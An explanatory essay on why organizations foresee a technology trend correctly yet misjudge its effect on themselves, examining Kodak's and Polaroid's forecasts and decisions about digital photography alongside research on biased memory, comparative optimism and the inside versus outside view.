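# How organizations misjudge what a technology trend will do to them

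## What counts as being right about a trend and wrong about yourself

Organizations facing a new technology have to predict how far it will spread and how it will affect them. Some get the spread right but misjudge the effect on themselves. The best-known cases come from digital photography, online retail, factory automation, email and container shipping, and firms and governments are now making the same two predictions about artificial intelligence.

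A trend forecast is a prediction about the world or an industry, such as "digital cameras will replace film". A local forecast is a prediction about how the trend will affect one organization's income, staff, tasks or survival. An organization commits a local misjudgment when its trend forecast is right and its local forecast is wrong. Most organizations that do this are incumbents, meaning they were already established in their field when the technology arrived.

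In 1999, when many shareholders expected the internet to make them rich, the investor Warren Buffett distinguished between predicting a technology's growth and predicting which companies would profit from it. *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999) reports that at least 2,000 makes of car had once existed in the United States, but only three American car companies remained by the 1990s. The country's airlines, taken together, had made no money between the start of aviation and 1992. Someone who foresaw the future of the car or the airplane perfectly would have learned very little about which company to own. Buffett acknowledged that losers can be easier to pick than winners, since the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 5 million in 1998. That exception matters for incumbents because new technology displaced some of them, as the car displaced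 the horse.

### Four ways for a local forecast to fail

The examples here are invented.

- A direction error gets the sign wrong. A travel agency foresees that people will book flights online, expects the extra traffic to raise its commissions, and watches them fall.
- A size error gets the amount wrong. A regional newspaper foresees that small ads will move to websites, budgets for losing a tenth of its advertising income, and loses two thirds.
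- A timing error gets the date wrong. A bank foresees that customers will pay by phone, closes half its branches to be ready within three years, and still has queues after ten.
- A channel error gets the route wrong. A law firm foresees software that reads contracts, braces for cheaper rivals, and loses the work because its own clients buy the software.

A single forecast can fail in more than one of these ways. Channel errors are the hardest to spot from outside, because a firm that correctly predicted it would lose a third of its income looks like a good forecaster even if the loss came from somewhere it had not defended.

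People can overestimate the threat a technology poses to an organization as well as underestimate it. In 1996 one leading observer expected the internet to "tear apart banking as we now know it". Birkinshaw (2023) points out in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies* that the established retail banks kept their dominant positions in most parts of the world by adding internet services to their branches and telephone lines. Among established booksellers, however, the internet caused a shake-out.

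### Why the two forecasts come apart

Profit is market size times market share times profit margin (the fraction of each sale left after costs). A trend forecast usually gives only the market size. Suppose a firm dominates a film market with sales of 100 and correctly forecasts a digital market of 150.

| Case | Market | Share | Margin | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, before the change | 100 | 70% | 60% | 42 |
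| Digital, if share and margin carry over | 150 | 70% | 60% | 63 |
| Digital, if both fall by about half | 150 | 40% | 30% | 18 |
| Digital, as it turns out | 150 | 20% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Digital, if the firm wins every sale | 150 | 100% | 5% | 7.5 |

The market grew as forecast, but the firm was ruined, with its profit down by more than 96 percent. Managers who assumed the old share and margin would carry over would have expected a profit of 63, a rise instead of a fall. Managers who expected both to drop by about half would have correctly predicted a fall in profit but got the amount wrong by a factor of twelve. As the last row shows, even a firm that sold every digital camera in the world would have earned less than a fifth of what film used to bring in, so better cameras or bolder marketing could not have restored the old income.

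The invented margins are close to those Larry Matteson, a former executive at the American film maker Kodak, recalled in an Economist article reposted by *Dead Media Beat* (2012): 70 cents on the dollar from film and "maybe five cents at most in digital." *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016) explains how share and margin can fall while a market grows. Film was so hard to manufacture that only two competitors could seriously challenge Kodak, whereas a good engineer could buy all the parts of a digital camera from suppliers who sold to anyone. Cheap parts on open sale probably help a technology spread, but they also let in rivals who drive the margin down, so a firm may be right about the trend and wrong about itself for the same reason.

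The formula leaves out income a firm may have from related products, such as paper or repairs, where channel errors often arise. It also leaves out fixed costs, which a firm can rarely cut as fast as its sales shrink.

### Where share, margin and timing come from

Share and margin depend heavily on complementary assets, the things a product needs to earn money, such as shops, service staff, brands or distribution. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* sorts these assets by how they and the innovation depend on each other. Generic assets, like most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory, serve many products. With specialized assets, the dependence runs only one way. Cospecialized assets and the innovation need each other, as container ships and their terminals do. Teece opens with the British firm EMI, which developed the CAT scanner, a machine that produces cross-sectional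 images of the body. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while later entrants took the market. An incumbent making a local forecast has to judge which of its own assets customers will still need once the technology has changed, as banks found that their branches still had some value.

Cannibalization is the loss of an organization's existing sales to its own new product. In the invented firm, a film sale of 10 earns 6 and a digital sale of 10 earns 0.5. If the customer would have kept buying film, each switch to digital costs the firm 5.5. If the customer was about to leave for a rival's camera, the same sale gains it 0.5. Whether the new product hurts or helps therefore depends on how many customers are leaving anyway, which is a difficult local forecast.

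A routine is an organization's settled way of doing a task, which continues unless someone changes it. For example, a company may routinely give each year's research money to the divisions with the highest margins. If film has the highest margins, the company will keep funding film research even after everyone there has concluded that film has no future.

Timing depends on how a technology's adoption grows over the years. The adoption curve tends to look like a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a leveling off. Suppose that 1 percent of customers adopt in the first year and 2 percent in the second. A straight line through those two points gives 6 percent in the sixth year, while doubling every year gives 32 percent. Digital cameras took 24 years to go from the first prototype, in 1975, to worldwide sales of a million a year, and only three more to outsell film cameras, according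 to Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*. A manager who predicts the shape of the curve correctly still has to decide when to switch to the new technology, which is the central problem in *Lessons From Kodak's S-Curve Problems* (2012). Switching early can be expensive too. Birkinshaw counts General Motors' EV1 electric car among the moves that firms made too quickly and at a large loss.

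### What local misjudgment is not

Some organizations miss the trend itself. Ken Olsen, who ran the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), apparently told Business Week in 1983 that the personal computer "will fall flat on its face in business", because users wanted to share files and have several people on one system. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found the passage as a search snippet and had not yet checked it on paper. If the quote is accurate, Olsen was wrong about the trend, so whatever followed for DEC is not a case of being right about a trend and wrong about yourself.

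Other organizations judge their own prospects correctly and choose not to act. Suppose the invented film firm does nothing, and its profit falls in equal steps from 42 to zero over ten years. It still collects 189 over that time, as much as its digital business would earn in 126 years. Its owners may reasonably prefer that, but to outsiders the choice looks like a failure to see the decline coming. A company's public silence doesn't show that it missed the danger either. Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, writes that managers avoided discussing the decline of film in public for fear of hastening it, and that critics took this for a failure to grasp the danger.

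Cases in which an organization acts well and loses anyway are the hardest to distinguish from misjudgments. Birkinshaw describes two drug companies that bet early on biotechnology, a field that by 2020 supplied eight of the world's top ten drugs. Eli Lilly bought Hybritech for $350 million in 1986 and sold it for $10 million ten years later. Roche bought a controlling stake in Genentech for $2.1 billion in 1990, and Roche's three best-selling drugs of the 2010s all came from Genentech. If Lilly's managers knew that success was unlikely and thought the potential gain justified the risk, they lost a gamble but misjudged nothing. Vinokurova and Kapoor interpret much of Kodak's history similarly.

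### A test for a genuine case

A case counts as a local misjudgment if it has three things:

1. a dated trend forecast from the organization itself, which turned out to be right;
2. a dated local forecast, or a dated plan that implies one;
3. a known outcome that contradicts the local forecast.

A plan can stand in for a forecast because a firm commits money to it. A firm that builds a factory with a thirty-year life for one product presumably expects to sell that product for much of that time. A plan is weaker evidence than a written forecast, though, since firms also spend money to insure against futures they think unlikely. The outcome must also be known, which can take a long time for a timing error. This test is strict and will exclude some real cases, because few managers leave a written record of whether they expect their own firm to survive.

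Claims need dates because memory is unreliable and errs in a particular direction. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies and, two years later, asked them what those strategies had been. Fifty-eight percent of the recollections disagreed with the earlier reports. Golden suspected faulty memory or a wish to put the past in a good light. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and found the problem less serious, arguing that recollections are usable if the measure that produces them is reliable and valid. Golden replied, in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* (1997), that they had not fully represented important parts of the research. Even by Miller, Cardinal and Glick's standard, a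 single anecdote from a retired executive is not enough, because nobody has tested its reliability or validity.

People can misremember their own results in a flattering way within about two months. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023) studied about 230 store managers who compete for bonuses every quarter. The researchers asked them to recall their rank in a tournament whose results they had received roughly two months earlier, and paid them $1.50 for an answer within ten places. The top performers remembered well, but those lower down made substantial errors and strongly tended to recall a better rank than their true one. The managers with the most flattering memories were also especially likely to be overconfident about the next tournament. They were recalling a number they had seen in print and cared about, so a recollection of what someone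 believed about an industry thirty years ago deserves even less trust.

Olsen again shows how this goes wrong. Many books and articles quote him as saying in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home". O'Toole traced the popular version to a 1984 book, whose footnote credits a 1982 interview with David Ahl, a former DEC employee whose plan to sell personal computers had failed because Olsen didn't support it. Olsen later called the usual reading ridiculous, and Snopes concludes that he meant a central computer running the whole household, including the lights and meals. His explanation is also a recollection, and neither side has a document from 1977.

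The same caution applies to memories that make the speaker look wise. *Why Fujifilm Survives (and Kodak May Not)* (2012) quotes a passage from The Economist in which Matteson "recalls writing a report in 1979" that described fairly accurately how each part of the market would go digital. He may well have written it, but until someone produces the report, his memory of it is a reason to search the archive and cannot meet the first condition of the test.

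Scholars who agree that a case is genuine still disagree about its cause. Vinokurova and Kapoor sort the usual explanations of incumbent failure into economic, organizational and cognitive ones. According to the cognitive explanation, managers see the trend clearly but picture their own place in it through the business they already know. According to the economic and organizational explanations, which are similar enough to treat together, managers may judge their prospects well enough, but the old business's profits and habits still shape what the organization does. Another possibility is that nobody was at fault, because the local effect depended on rivals, prices and later inventions that no one inside the organization could have predicted at the time.

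## Kodak and digital photography

Contrary to the usual account, Kodak's managers saw digital photography coming. A Kodak engineer built a portable digital camera in 1975, and by 1978 the company was forecasting that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, as it did. Kodak misjudged when the digital business would become profitable and where its money would come from.

Kodak had always sold cameras cheaply and made its profit on film. Its founder, George Eastman, estimated that each camera would lead to the sale of at least twenty rolls. This model worked for a century, and annual sales passed $10 billion in 1981, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What’s Wrong with This Picture*. Kodak's planners therefore had to work out both when people would buy digital cameras and what they would keep buying afterwards, as they had with film.

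### What Kodak forecast

Kodak engineer Steve Sasson finished his prototype digital camera in 1975. It recorded 10,000 pixels, about a thousandth of the detail in a frame of 35 mm film. In a technical report the next year, he wrote that such a camera, once improved, might "substantially impact the way pictures will be taken in the future". He imagined people storing pictures on removable memory and sending them over ordinary communication lines. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor's *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (2022), which quotes the report, Sasson's supervisor asked the head of the division whether the work should go on and was told, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. Its managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, and they objected to the low resolution and high cost.

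The 1978 forecast is the strongest evidence that Kodak got the trend right, but it is poorly documented. It appears in that paper, which is a June 2022 draft, and in Vinokurova and Kapoor's January 2022 draft, but neither quotes the document or cites an archive for it. Vinokurova and Kapoor's published 2025 article omits it, along with two other numbers used below, the share of research money that Kodak spent on digital technology and its digital loss in 1997. Authors cut material for many reasons, so the omission is not a retraction. They had also collected forecasting models of digital adoption from former Kodak staff, so a document probably exists. If they describe the forecast accurately, it was right, because digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002.

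Sony demonstrated an electronic still camera in Tokyo in August 1981. That year Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, studied how fast such cameras would spread. Chunka Mui, a consulting colleague of his, describes the study in a Forbes article reposted as *How Kodak Failed* (2018). Barabba looked at the cost of digital equipment, the quality of its pictures and prints, and how well cameras, screens and printers would work together. He concluded that digital photography could replace Kodak's film business, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare. This account comes from Barabba's own book, published about thirty years after the study.

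Film sales began to decline only in 2001, twenty years after Barabba's study, so his estimate of ten years was right if he meant it as a minimum but a decade early if he meant it as a date. Early electronic cameras were expensive. Sony had said its camera would cost about $660, but the version it launched in the United States in 1987 cost $4,000. Canon got to market first, in 1986, with a camera that needed a separate viewer, printer and transmitter, and a newspaper that bought the whole set paid $31,690. Meanwhile, four out of five film cameras in use had cost less than $50.

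Some people at Kodak may instead have expected the change too late. Timnovate (2012), a blog, quotes a press report in which the consultant Adam Crescenzi recalls a study that his firm, the Index Group, gave to Kodak's marketing division in the mid-1980s. The consultants predicted that digital technology would take over film by 2000. He said the division told them it would not happen until after 2020 and "laughed it off". This is a second-hand recollection from someone whose advice Kodak rejected, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, though, Kodak had at least two forecasts about two decades apart, and the people selling film believed the later one.

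### What Kodak did about it

Kodak began spending on digital photography long before there was much of a market for it. In 1972 it assigned 22 researchers to electronic sensors. From the early 1980s it devoted about a third of its research budget to digital technology, according to Vinokurova and Kapoor's January draft. Kodak usually spent 5 or 6 percent of sales on research, so a third of the budget would have been at least $170 million a year at 1981 sales.

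The money produced inventions. In 1986 Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels, and the camera that used it could make small prints about as sharp as those from film. In 1991 Kodak launched the first commercially available digital single-lens reflex camera, which was aimed at professionals and priced at $20,000 to $25,000. By 1994 it had sold 974 cameras in the series. At $25,000 each, those sales would have brought in at most about $24 million over four years, while the company's total sales were in the billions.

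For ordinary customers, Kodak tried to combine film and digital technology. Photo CD, launched in 1992, let people keep shooting film and get back a disc with up to 100 high-resolution scans, which they could view on a television through a special player. The player cost $350 to $500 and each disc $20. Vinokurova and Kapoor think Kodak was wrong to market the disc to families, since it suited estate agents and professional photographers. In 1996 Kodak and four Japanese firms introduced the Advanced Photo System, a new film format they had developed together. The partners expected to sell eight million cameras in 1997 but sold fewer than half that. Of these hybrid products, only the kiosks where shoppers edited and printed their own pictures made a profit.

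Kodak also looked for a higher-margin business outside photography, because its managers' worst case was that digital cameras would earn only the thin margins of consumer electronics, which could not support a company built on film. In January 1988 Kodak bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, a 62 percent premium over its share price. The managers hoped to turn some of the 500,000 chemical compounds from Kodak's film research into medicines. The purchase raised Kodak's debt from 35 percent of its capital to more than half.

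Sterling's heart drugs disappointed in trials, and a wave of mergers created rivals with much larger research budgets. George Fisher, who came from Motorola to run Kodak in 1993, found that its photography, chemicals and drug businesses all needed cash, but only film generated much. He sold Sterling in three pieces in 1994 for a total of about $6.2 billion, based on prices given by Vinokurova and Kapoor. That was more than Kodak had paid, not counting six years of interest and research spending.

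Fisher bet on digital cameras and expected the business to start breaking even in 1997, but according to the January draft it lost $440 million that year. He said later that Kodak had thought digital would come fast and needed an interim strategy when it didn't. During the same years, he and his finance chief quietly sought a buyer for the whole company and held merger talks with firms as different as Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, but none of them bought it.

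The mass market for digital cameras finally arrived around 2000, and Kodak was ready for it. It had the largest share of the American market in 2004 and 2005. But its digital business did not break even until 2003, and by then so many firms made cameras that hardly any of them earned much. Royalties on Kodak's digital patents helped. In 2005 Kodak promoted Antonio Perez to chief executive. He had built up Hewlett-Packard's printer business before joining Kodak in 2003, and in 2007 Kodak launched its own inkjet printers. The printers cost about $50 more than rival machines, but their ink cost half as much. Kodak could not pay for both the printer business and the closing of its film factories, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

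### Scoring the forecasts

| Date | Forecast or plan | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Digital photography replaces film in the 2000s | Digital cameras outsold film cameras in 2002 | None |
| 1981 | Kodak has about ten years to prepare | Film sales began to fall in 2001 | Timing, if ten years was a date: a decade early |
| Mid-1980s | Digital takes over only after 2020 (one consultant's memory) | As above | Timing: about two decades late |
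| Before 1997 | The digital business breaks even in 1997 | It lost $440 million that year and broke even in 2003 | Timing: six years early |
| 2007 | Ink for home photo printing replaces some of film's profits | Phones made most prints unnecessary | Channel |

The first row is a trend forecast. The others are local forecasts or plans that imply one.

Kodak's leaders were mostly right about whether digital photography would help or hurt the company. If they had expected it to make Kodak richer, they would have had little reason to buy a drug company for $5.1 billion, and even less to offer Kodak itself to a soap maker. They also did not expect film to collapse at once. In a March 1994 press release, which Vinokurova and Kapoor quote, Kodak predicted that most of its profit would come from its established products for many years. That was a fair forecast, since film sales held up for another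 seven years.

It is harder to judge whether Kodak foresaw the size of the change, because Vinokurova and Kapoor report no dated estimate of what digital photography would earn once it matured. They do find that until the late 1990s Kodak's leaders judged digital projects by whether they could match film's profits. But that was a hope or a standard, and managers can apply a standard without expecting any project to meet it. Kodak ended up with roughly the margins of consumer electronics, which its managers had considered the worst case.

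The record is clearest on timing. The best-documented error is that Fisher expected digital photography too soon, the opposite of the mistake in the legend. Being early was expensive. In 1992 Ty Govatos, a securities analyst, complained about Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he thought was losing the company $200 million to $400 million a year.

The channel error did the most lasting damage. Kodak expected to lose film sales but make money again when customers printed their digital pictures on its paper, at its kiosks and finally with its ink. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that the company treated digital as something to plug into its existing model. It planned to make money on images, which it assumed people would store and print, rather than on cameras. Executives at Polaroid, the instant-camera maker, made much the same assumption. Analysts at Lehman Brothers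 also supported it, writing in 2000 that Kodak needed full ownership of inkjet technology because ink was one of the few products with margins like film's.

Apple introduced the iPhone in the same year that Kodak introduced its printer. In Lehigh Business' *Natalya Vinokurova on What Happened to Kodak* (2025), a podcast transcript, Vinokurova points out that smartphones removed the need for a separate camera and the need to print a picture to show it to someone. The same device therefore displaced both the product in which Kodak had just led the American market and the one it was counting on next. She adds that, according to research at Stanford, Kodak had anticipated something like Facebook and Instagram in 1996. If that is right, somebody at Kodak had imagined people sharing photographs on screens eleven years before the company staked its future on ink. It would be useful to know whether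 that idea ever reached the people planning the printers.

Shih, who ran the consumer digital business, concedes this error, although he defends Kodak's management on most other points. He says managers constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film but did not fully recognize what it would do to printing. Each roll of film had also brought customers into shops three times, to buy it, drop it off and collect the prints, and photo processing was among the most profitable things many chains did. Once that traffic shrank, shops had no reason to stay loyal to Kodak, and many were happy to buy their paper and chemicals from Fuji.

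### Did Kodak waste its ten years?

Barabba (2018), in *Learning by revisiting assumptions*, faults Kodak for deciding not to focus its investments on digital technology in the 1980s. He argues that Kodak could have developed its own digital camera faster, bought companies with leading digital technology, installed managers who understood the technology, and led the industry into mass-market digital photography.

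Kodak acted on the warning about digital photography. It spent a third of its research money on the technology, and critics on Wall Street accused it of panic. The case that it lacked focus is stronger than the case that it did nothing. What Kodak paid for Sterling would have funded about thirty years of its digital research at the 1981 rate. Kodak was also developing copiers to compete with Xerox, whose copier revenues alone matched Kodak's total sales.

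It is much less clear that Barabba's remedy would have worked. The obstacles to selling digital cameras in the 1980s and early 1990s lay largely outside Kodak. Some of the early models needed ten AA batteries to take 70 pictures. Home computers lacked the memory and speed to handle large image files, and as late as 1996 a color inkjet printer could take ten minutes to print one large photograph. Even if Kodak had built a better camera sooner, it would still have had to wait for batteries, home computers and printers to improve. Leading the industry into the mass market, as Barabba wanted, might not have been enough either. Kodak did lead the American market in 2004 and 2005, but the profits were too small to save it. Vinokurova argues in the podcast that even the top share was not enough and that, with dozens of competitors, only a dominant share could have paid off.

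Shih also doubts that Kodak could have won by making the components. Digital cameras depended on semiconductors, which are very different from film chemistry, and he thinks Kodak had little hope of supplying image sensors competitively in volume, even though it had invented the color filter used on virtually all of them. Shih has an obvious interest in this argument, since he ran the business that failed to earn enough. But firms with the right skills also struggled. Sony lost its lead in televisions once anyone could assemble a set from standard digital parts, and a retired Panasonic executive told Shih that the same change had turned his company's products into commodities.

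Vinokurova and Kapoor go further and argue that inertia, the tendency of a successful organization to carry on as before, explains little of Kodak's failure. Their January draft blames a combination of three conditions. Film was so profitable that every alternative looked poor beside it. Nobody knew when customers would switch, what they would use digital pictures for, or which business model would make money. And film kept growing through the 1990s while digital lost money, which made film look healthier than it was, a pattern also found in other industries. Together these conditions made it hard for Kodak to stick with any new business long enough to learn whether it would work. The 2025 article replaces the third condition with pressure from shareholders, analysts and credit-rating agencies over the short-term cost of the new ventures.

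This is the best-researched account of Kodak, but one weakness is its choice of witnesses. For the January draft, the researchers interviewed 27 people from Kodak, who had spent an average of 24 years there. The list includes Shih, Fisher and Sasson but not Barabba. The researchers rightly checked the interviews against annual reports, speeches and company files, but long-serving insiders probably tend to remember a company that tried hard. Because Shih was one of the people interviewed, this account is also not independent of his.

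The second weakness is that they count research spending, new products and new managers as evidence against inertia. Kodak had plenty of all three, but a company can spend heavily on a new technology and still expect it to make money in the old way. Kodak's long search for a product customers would have to keep buying, which ended with ink, looks rather like Eastman's twenty rolls of film per camera. The drafts do acknowledge one case of this thinking, in copiers. Kodak was used to selling cheap equipment through dealers and hesitated to lease expensive machines as Xerox did. The 2025 article blames the copier business's problems more on Xerox's fierce response.

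Perhaps Kodak could have used the ten years to work out how to shrink its film business, a problem that Barabba's list leaves out. Shih describes how hard this is. Kodak coated film in rolls 60 inches wide, in the dark, with as many as 24 layers, and the process was economical only in large batches. Film also had a limited shelf life, so Kodak could not make several years' supply at once. Shih remembers a year when sales of one type of film came to less than a single batch. No one could justify the cost of smaller production lines, and dropping a film pushed the photographers who used it, especially professionals, towards digital. For a while, film for cinemas covered much of the factory overhead. Then theaters moved to digital projection, and Kodak could not cut costs fast enough.

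Kodak might have had more cash in 2011 if it had spent the 1980s learning to make film in small quantities and had not borrowed billions to buy Sterling. This is speculative, and it assumes that film sales would have fallen slowly enough for small production runs to be profitable. The strategy would also have required planning for decline while film sales were still growing, which few boards would have welcomed.

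### The comparison with Fujifilm

Fujifilm, Kodak's smaller Japanese rival, faced the same collapse in film sales and survived. The comparison is tempting because the two companies were so alike. Both made color film, which very few firms could do, and both moved into digital cameras. Like Kodak, Fujifilm experimented with hybrids, and in 1984 it showed a system for viewing film pictures on a television. According to the January draft, the two companies spent a similar percentage of sales on research from 1971 onwards.

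That rules out the simple explanation that Kodak failed because it spent too little on research. But the percentages cover all research at each firm, so they don't show how much went to digital cameras, film, drugs or anything else. They are also shares of sales, and Fujifilm was the smaller company, with 81,000 employees at its peak against more than 145,000 at Kodak in the 1980s, so a similar share presumably paid for less research.

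Kodak and Fujifilm both diversified, contrary to the popular account that only Fujifilm did, but Kodak gave up its new businesses. Fujifilm went into drugs and cosmetics, and Kodak bought the drug company Sterling in 1988. Kodak then separated from Eastman Chemical, its chemicals subsidiary, around the end of 1993, sold Sterling in 1994, and concentrated on photography a few years before film began to decline. Shih thinks that Fujifilm succeeded by applying its skills in complex chemistry and high-speed coating to other products, and that Kodak might have done the same if it had kept Eastman Chemical.

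Diversification may well be why Fujifilm survived and Kodak did not, but a comparison of two companies cannot establish it. They also differed in size, home market and debt (Kodak owed $9.5 billion in 1993), and any of these differences could explain the outcome. Kodak also had a reason at the time to retreat from drugs and chemicals, because it could not fund them all out of film. Fujifilm's survival does not show that Barabba was right either. It came from products other than cameras, so it does not suggest that a faster move into digital photography would have replaced the profits of film.

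Whether a company survives is also a crude measure of how its owners did. When Kodak separated from Eastman Chemical, it gave shareholders one share in the new company for every four they held in Kodak. Eastman became a major producer of chemicals, fibers and plastics. A shareholder who kept both stocks lost the photography business but still owned part of a chemical company that had grown out of film, a result not far from that of Fujifilm's owners.

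## The view that managers' beliefs distort the local forecast

Many scholars think companies misjudge new technologies because of what managers believe about their own business. On this view, managers revise their estimate of the market but keep their old idea of what customers pay for, so a company can spend heavily on a new technology and still pursue the wrong business. Kodak, for example, spent years looking for something that customers would have to keep buying, and settled on ink.

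The classic case for this view is Tripsas and Gavetti's *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (2000), a detailed study of the instant-camera maker Polaroid. They argued that managers' understanding of the world directs where a company searches for new products, and therefore which skills it builds.

### Polaroid

Edwin Land founded Polaroid in 1937, and the company sold its first instant camera in 1948. Sales grew by 23 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to *Polaroid*, Davies's MIT lecture slides summarizing the study. The profit came from film. *Losing Focus*, a Boston magazine article that a former employee wrote soon after Polaroid's bankruptcy in October 2001, puts the gross profit on film at more than 60 percent and says that Polaroid had lost money on cameras since 1976. Customers typically used five packs of film in their first year, half as many in the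 second and fewer after that, so Polaroid had to sell about 1.5 million cameras a year to keep film sales steady. Davies quotes insiders who compared the business to razors and blades and said that "all the money is in the software", meaning film.

Polaroid recognized the trend early. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, and by 1989 digital imaging accounted for more than 40 percent of its research spending. According to seminar notes in MIT Communications Forum's *Electronic Still Photography* (1986), Hugh MacKenzie of Polaroid said in October 1986 that people would soon view and crop their pictures on a screen and send them by telephone, and that photo processing might be unrecognizable in ten years. He wrongly expected a million-pixel camera to cost $350 to $400 by 1990. He also noticed that companies rooted in chemistry thought about photography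 in terms of the print, while electronics companies thought in terms of the screen. He still predicted "a lot of hard copies", meaning pictures on paper.

Others at Polaroid expected the same. The National's *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall* (2021) reproduces a 1985 company flow chart in which everything leads to one box labeled "Instant Hard Copy". At its 1991 annual meeting, Polaroid gave shareholders a sheet showing a Polaroid camera and print alongside a scanner, a computer and a laser printer. Buse, who worked in the company's archive, observes in *Polaroid into digital* that the sheet showed the right technological future but not that it would make the Polaroid print obsolete. That July, Polaroid's chief executive, MacAllister Booth, told Fortune (*The New Look of Photography*, 1991) that he aimed to make good, cheap prints from digital images within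 moments, adding, "People will always want that."

Booth had reasons to think so. As simple 35-millimeter cameras spread, the number of photographs Americans took rose from five billion in 1970 to 17 billion in 1990. Office computers had not replaced paper either, and sales of printout paper had risen by more than 50 percent since 1980. But the same article contained contrary evidence. Camcorder sales had grown from 500,000 in 1985 to three million in 1990, and owners were happy to watch the results on television without printing anything. Alex Henderson, an analyst at Prudential Securities, correctly identified how film manufacturers would lose their income when he said of Kodak's planned photo discs that customers might want "the disks and not the prints", and that there was not much money in that.

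Polaroid managers' beliefs seem to have affected what the company spent its digital money on more than how much it spent. In 1991 half of its $147 million research budget went to electronics, but much of the resulting work used up film or something like it. A $1,500 printer put computer images onto Polaroid film. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff* describes Helios, a hospital system that used a laser to produce X-ray images on dry film in about 90 seconds. Kodak paid Polaroid $925 million in 1991 for infringing its patents, and Booth put $300 million of that into a factory for the Helios film and another $300 million into research for the medical business. Together these investments were about eight times Polaroid's annual spending on electronics research. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the division that included Helios lost $190 million in a single year,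 and the business eventually failed.

Polaroid had a prototype of a filmless digital camera in 1992, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*, but did not announce the product until March 1996, at $3,000 to $5,000. By then the camera had about 40 rivals, and Helios had received up to four times as much money, according to a summary of Tripsas and Gavetti's study by the blog Enterprise Garage. The museum blames management "and several other reasons" for the delay, so the belief in film may not account for all of it. Booth had also told Fortune that a good electronic camera for under $500 within five years would be a miracle, which was a reasonable argument for waiting.

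Polaroid kept believing in prints to the end. In June 2001, four months before the bankruptcy, Booth's successor, Gary DiCamillo, announced that the company had to focus on two new "instant digital printing technologies" (Haley 2001, *Polaroid Cuts Jobs, Focuses on Digital Photography*).

Polaroid therefore meets all three conditions for a local misjudgment, and its documents are better than Kodak's. It is less certain that the misjudgment ruined the company. In 2000 people bought roughly 14 million instant cameras worldwide and 11 million digital ones, and Polaroid sold more cameras than ever. But it also had nearly $1 billion of long-term debt, much of it borrowed to fight off a takeover in 1988, and one-hour photo shops had been taking its customers since the 1980s. Polaroid sold cheap digital cameras that were among the top sellers at Wal-Mart, but the margins were tiny. Managers who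 believed hardware would earn little profit were right, but they wrongly assumed that the company could still profit from something like film.

### Comparative optimism

One possible reason capable managers hold on to such an assumption is comparative optimism, the tendency to think that bad events are likelier to happen to other people. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how much their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. Accurate answers should have averaged out to about zero, but the students on the whole rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. A manager with the same tendency could believe that digital cameras would ruin film companies and still expect his own company to be an exception. MacKenzie's forecast of upheaval for photo processors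 and a fine future for prints looks a little like this, though he may simply have been reasoning well, since Polaroid's film didn't need photo processors.

Part of the effect may be an artifact of how researchers measure it. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011) shows that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. As a simplified example, suppose that an illness will strike 10 of 100 students, and that every student knows whether he or she will get it. The average risk is 10 percent. Ninety students have a risk of zero, 10 points below average, and ten have a risk of 100 percent, 90 points above, so the differences cancel out. Now suppose the students rate their risk relative to the average on a scale from −3 to +3, with each step worth 10 points. The 90 healthy students answer −1. The other ten should answer +9 but can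 go no higher than +3. The average answer is −0.6, so the group looks optimistic although nobody has misjudged their risk.

The same arithmetic would make people look too pessimistic about rare good events, so researchers can partly separate the artifact from real optimism by asking about those too. They can also avoid the problem by comparing forecasts with results. In this respect, the American store managers who misremembered their tournament ranks provide better evidence than Weinstein's students, because the next ranking showed which managers had been overconfident.

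Another explanation for the students' answers, which doesn't require vanity, is that people comparing themselves with others tend to think hard about their own chances and very little about anyone else's. In companies, this would be what Lovallo and Kahneman call competitor neglect. A company knows its own plans, patents and engineers in detail, but knows its rivals mostly from their press releases. The same habit could make a company too gloomy if its own position looked weak.

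### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique. They forecast from their own plan and the scenarios they can imagine (the inside view) and neglect the statistics of similar cases (the outside view).

Kahneman's favorite example is a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to finish in about two years. One member, Seymour, knew that similar teams had done badly, and he forecast that theirs would do slightly worse. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, by which time the education ministry had lost interest. In the McKinsey Quarterly version, Kahneman says that the striking accuracy of the outside view was surely a fluke and should not count as evidence for it. He argues more generally that a well-chosen set of comparable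 cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

The inside view produces optimism partly because a plan can fail in more ways than its author considers. Polaroid's plan for digital photography required people to take digital pictures, want them on paper, want them at once, buy Polaroid's materials and pay film-like prices for them. If a manager had thought each of these 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, every step would have looked safe, but the chance of all five would have been only 33 percent.

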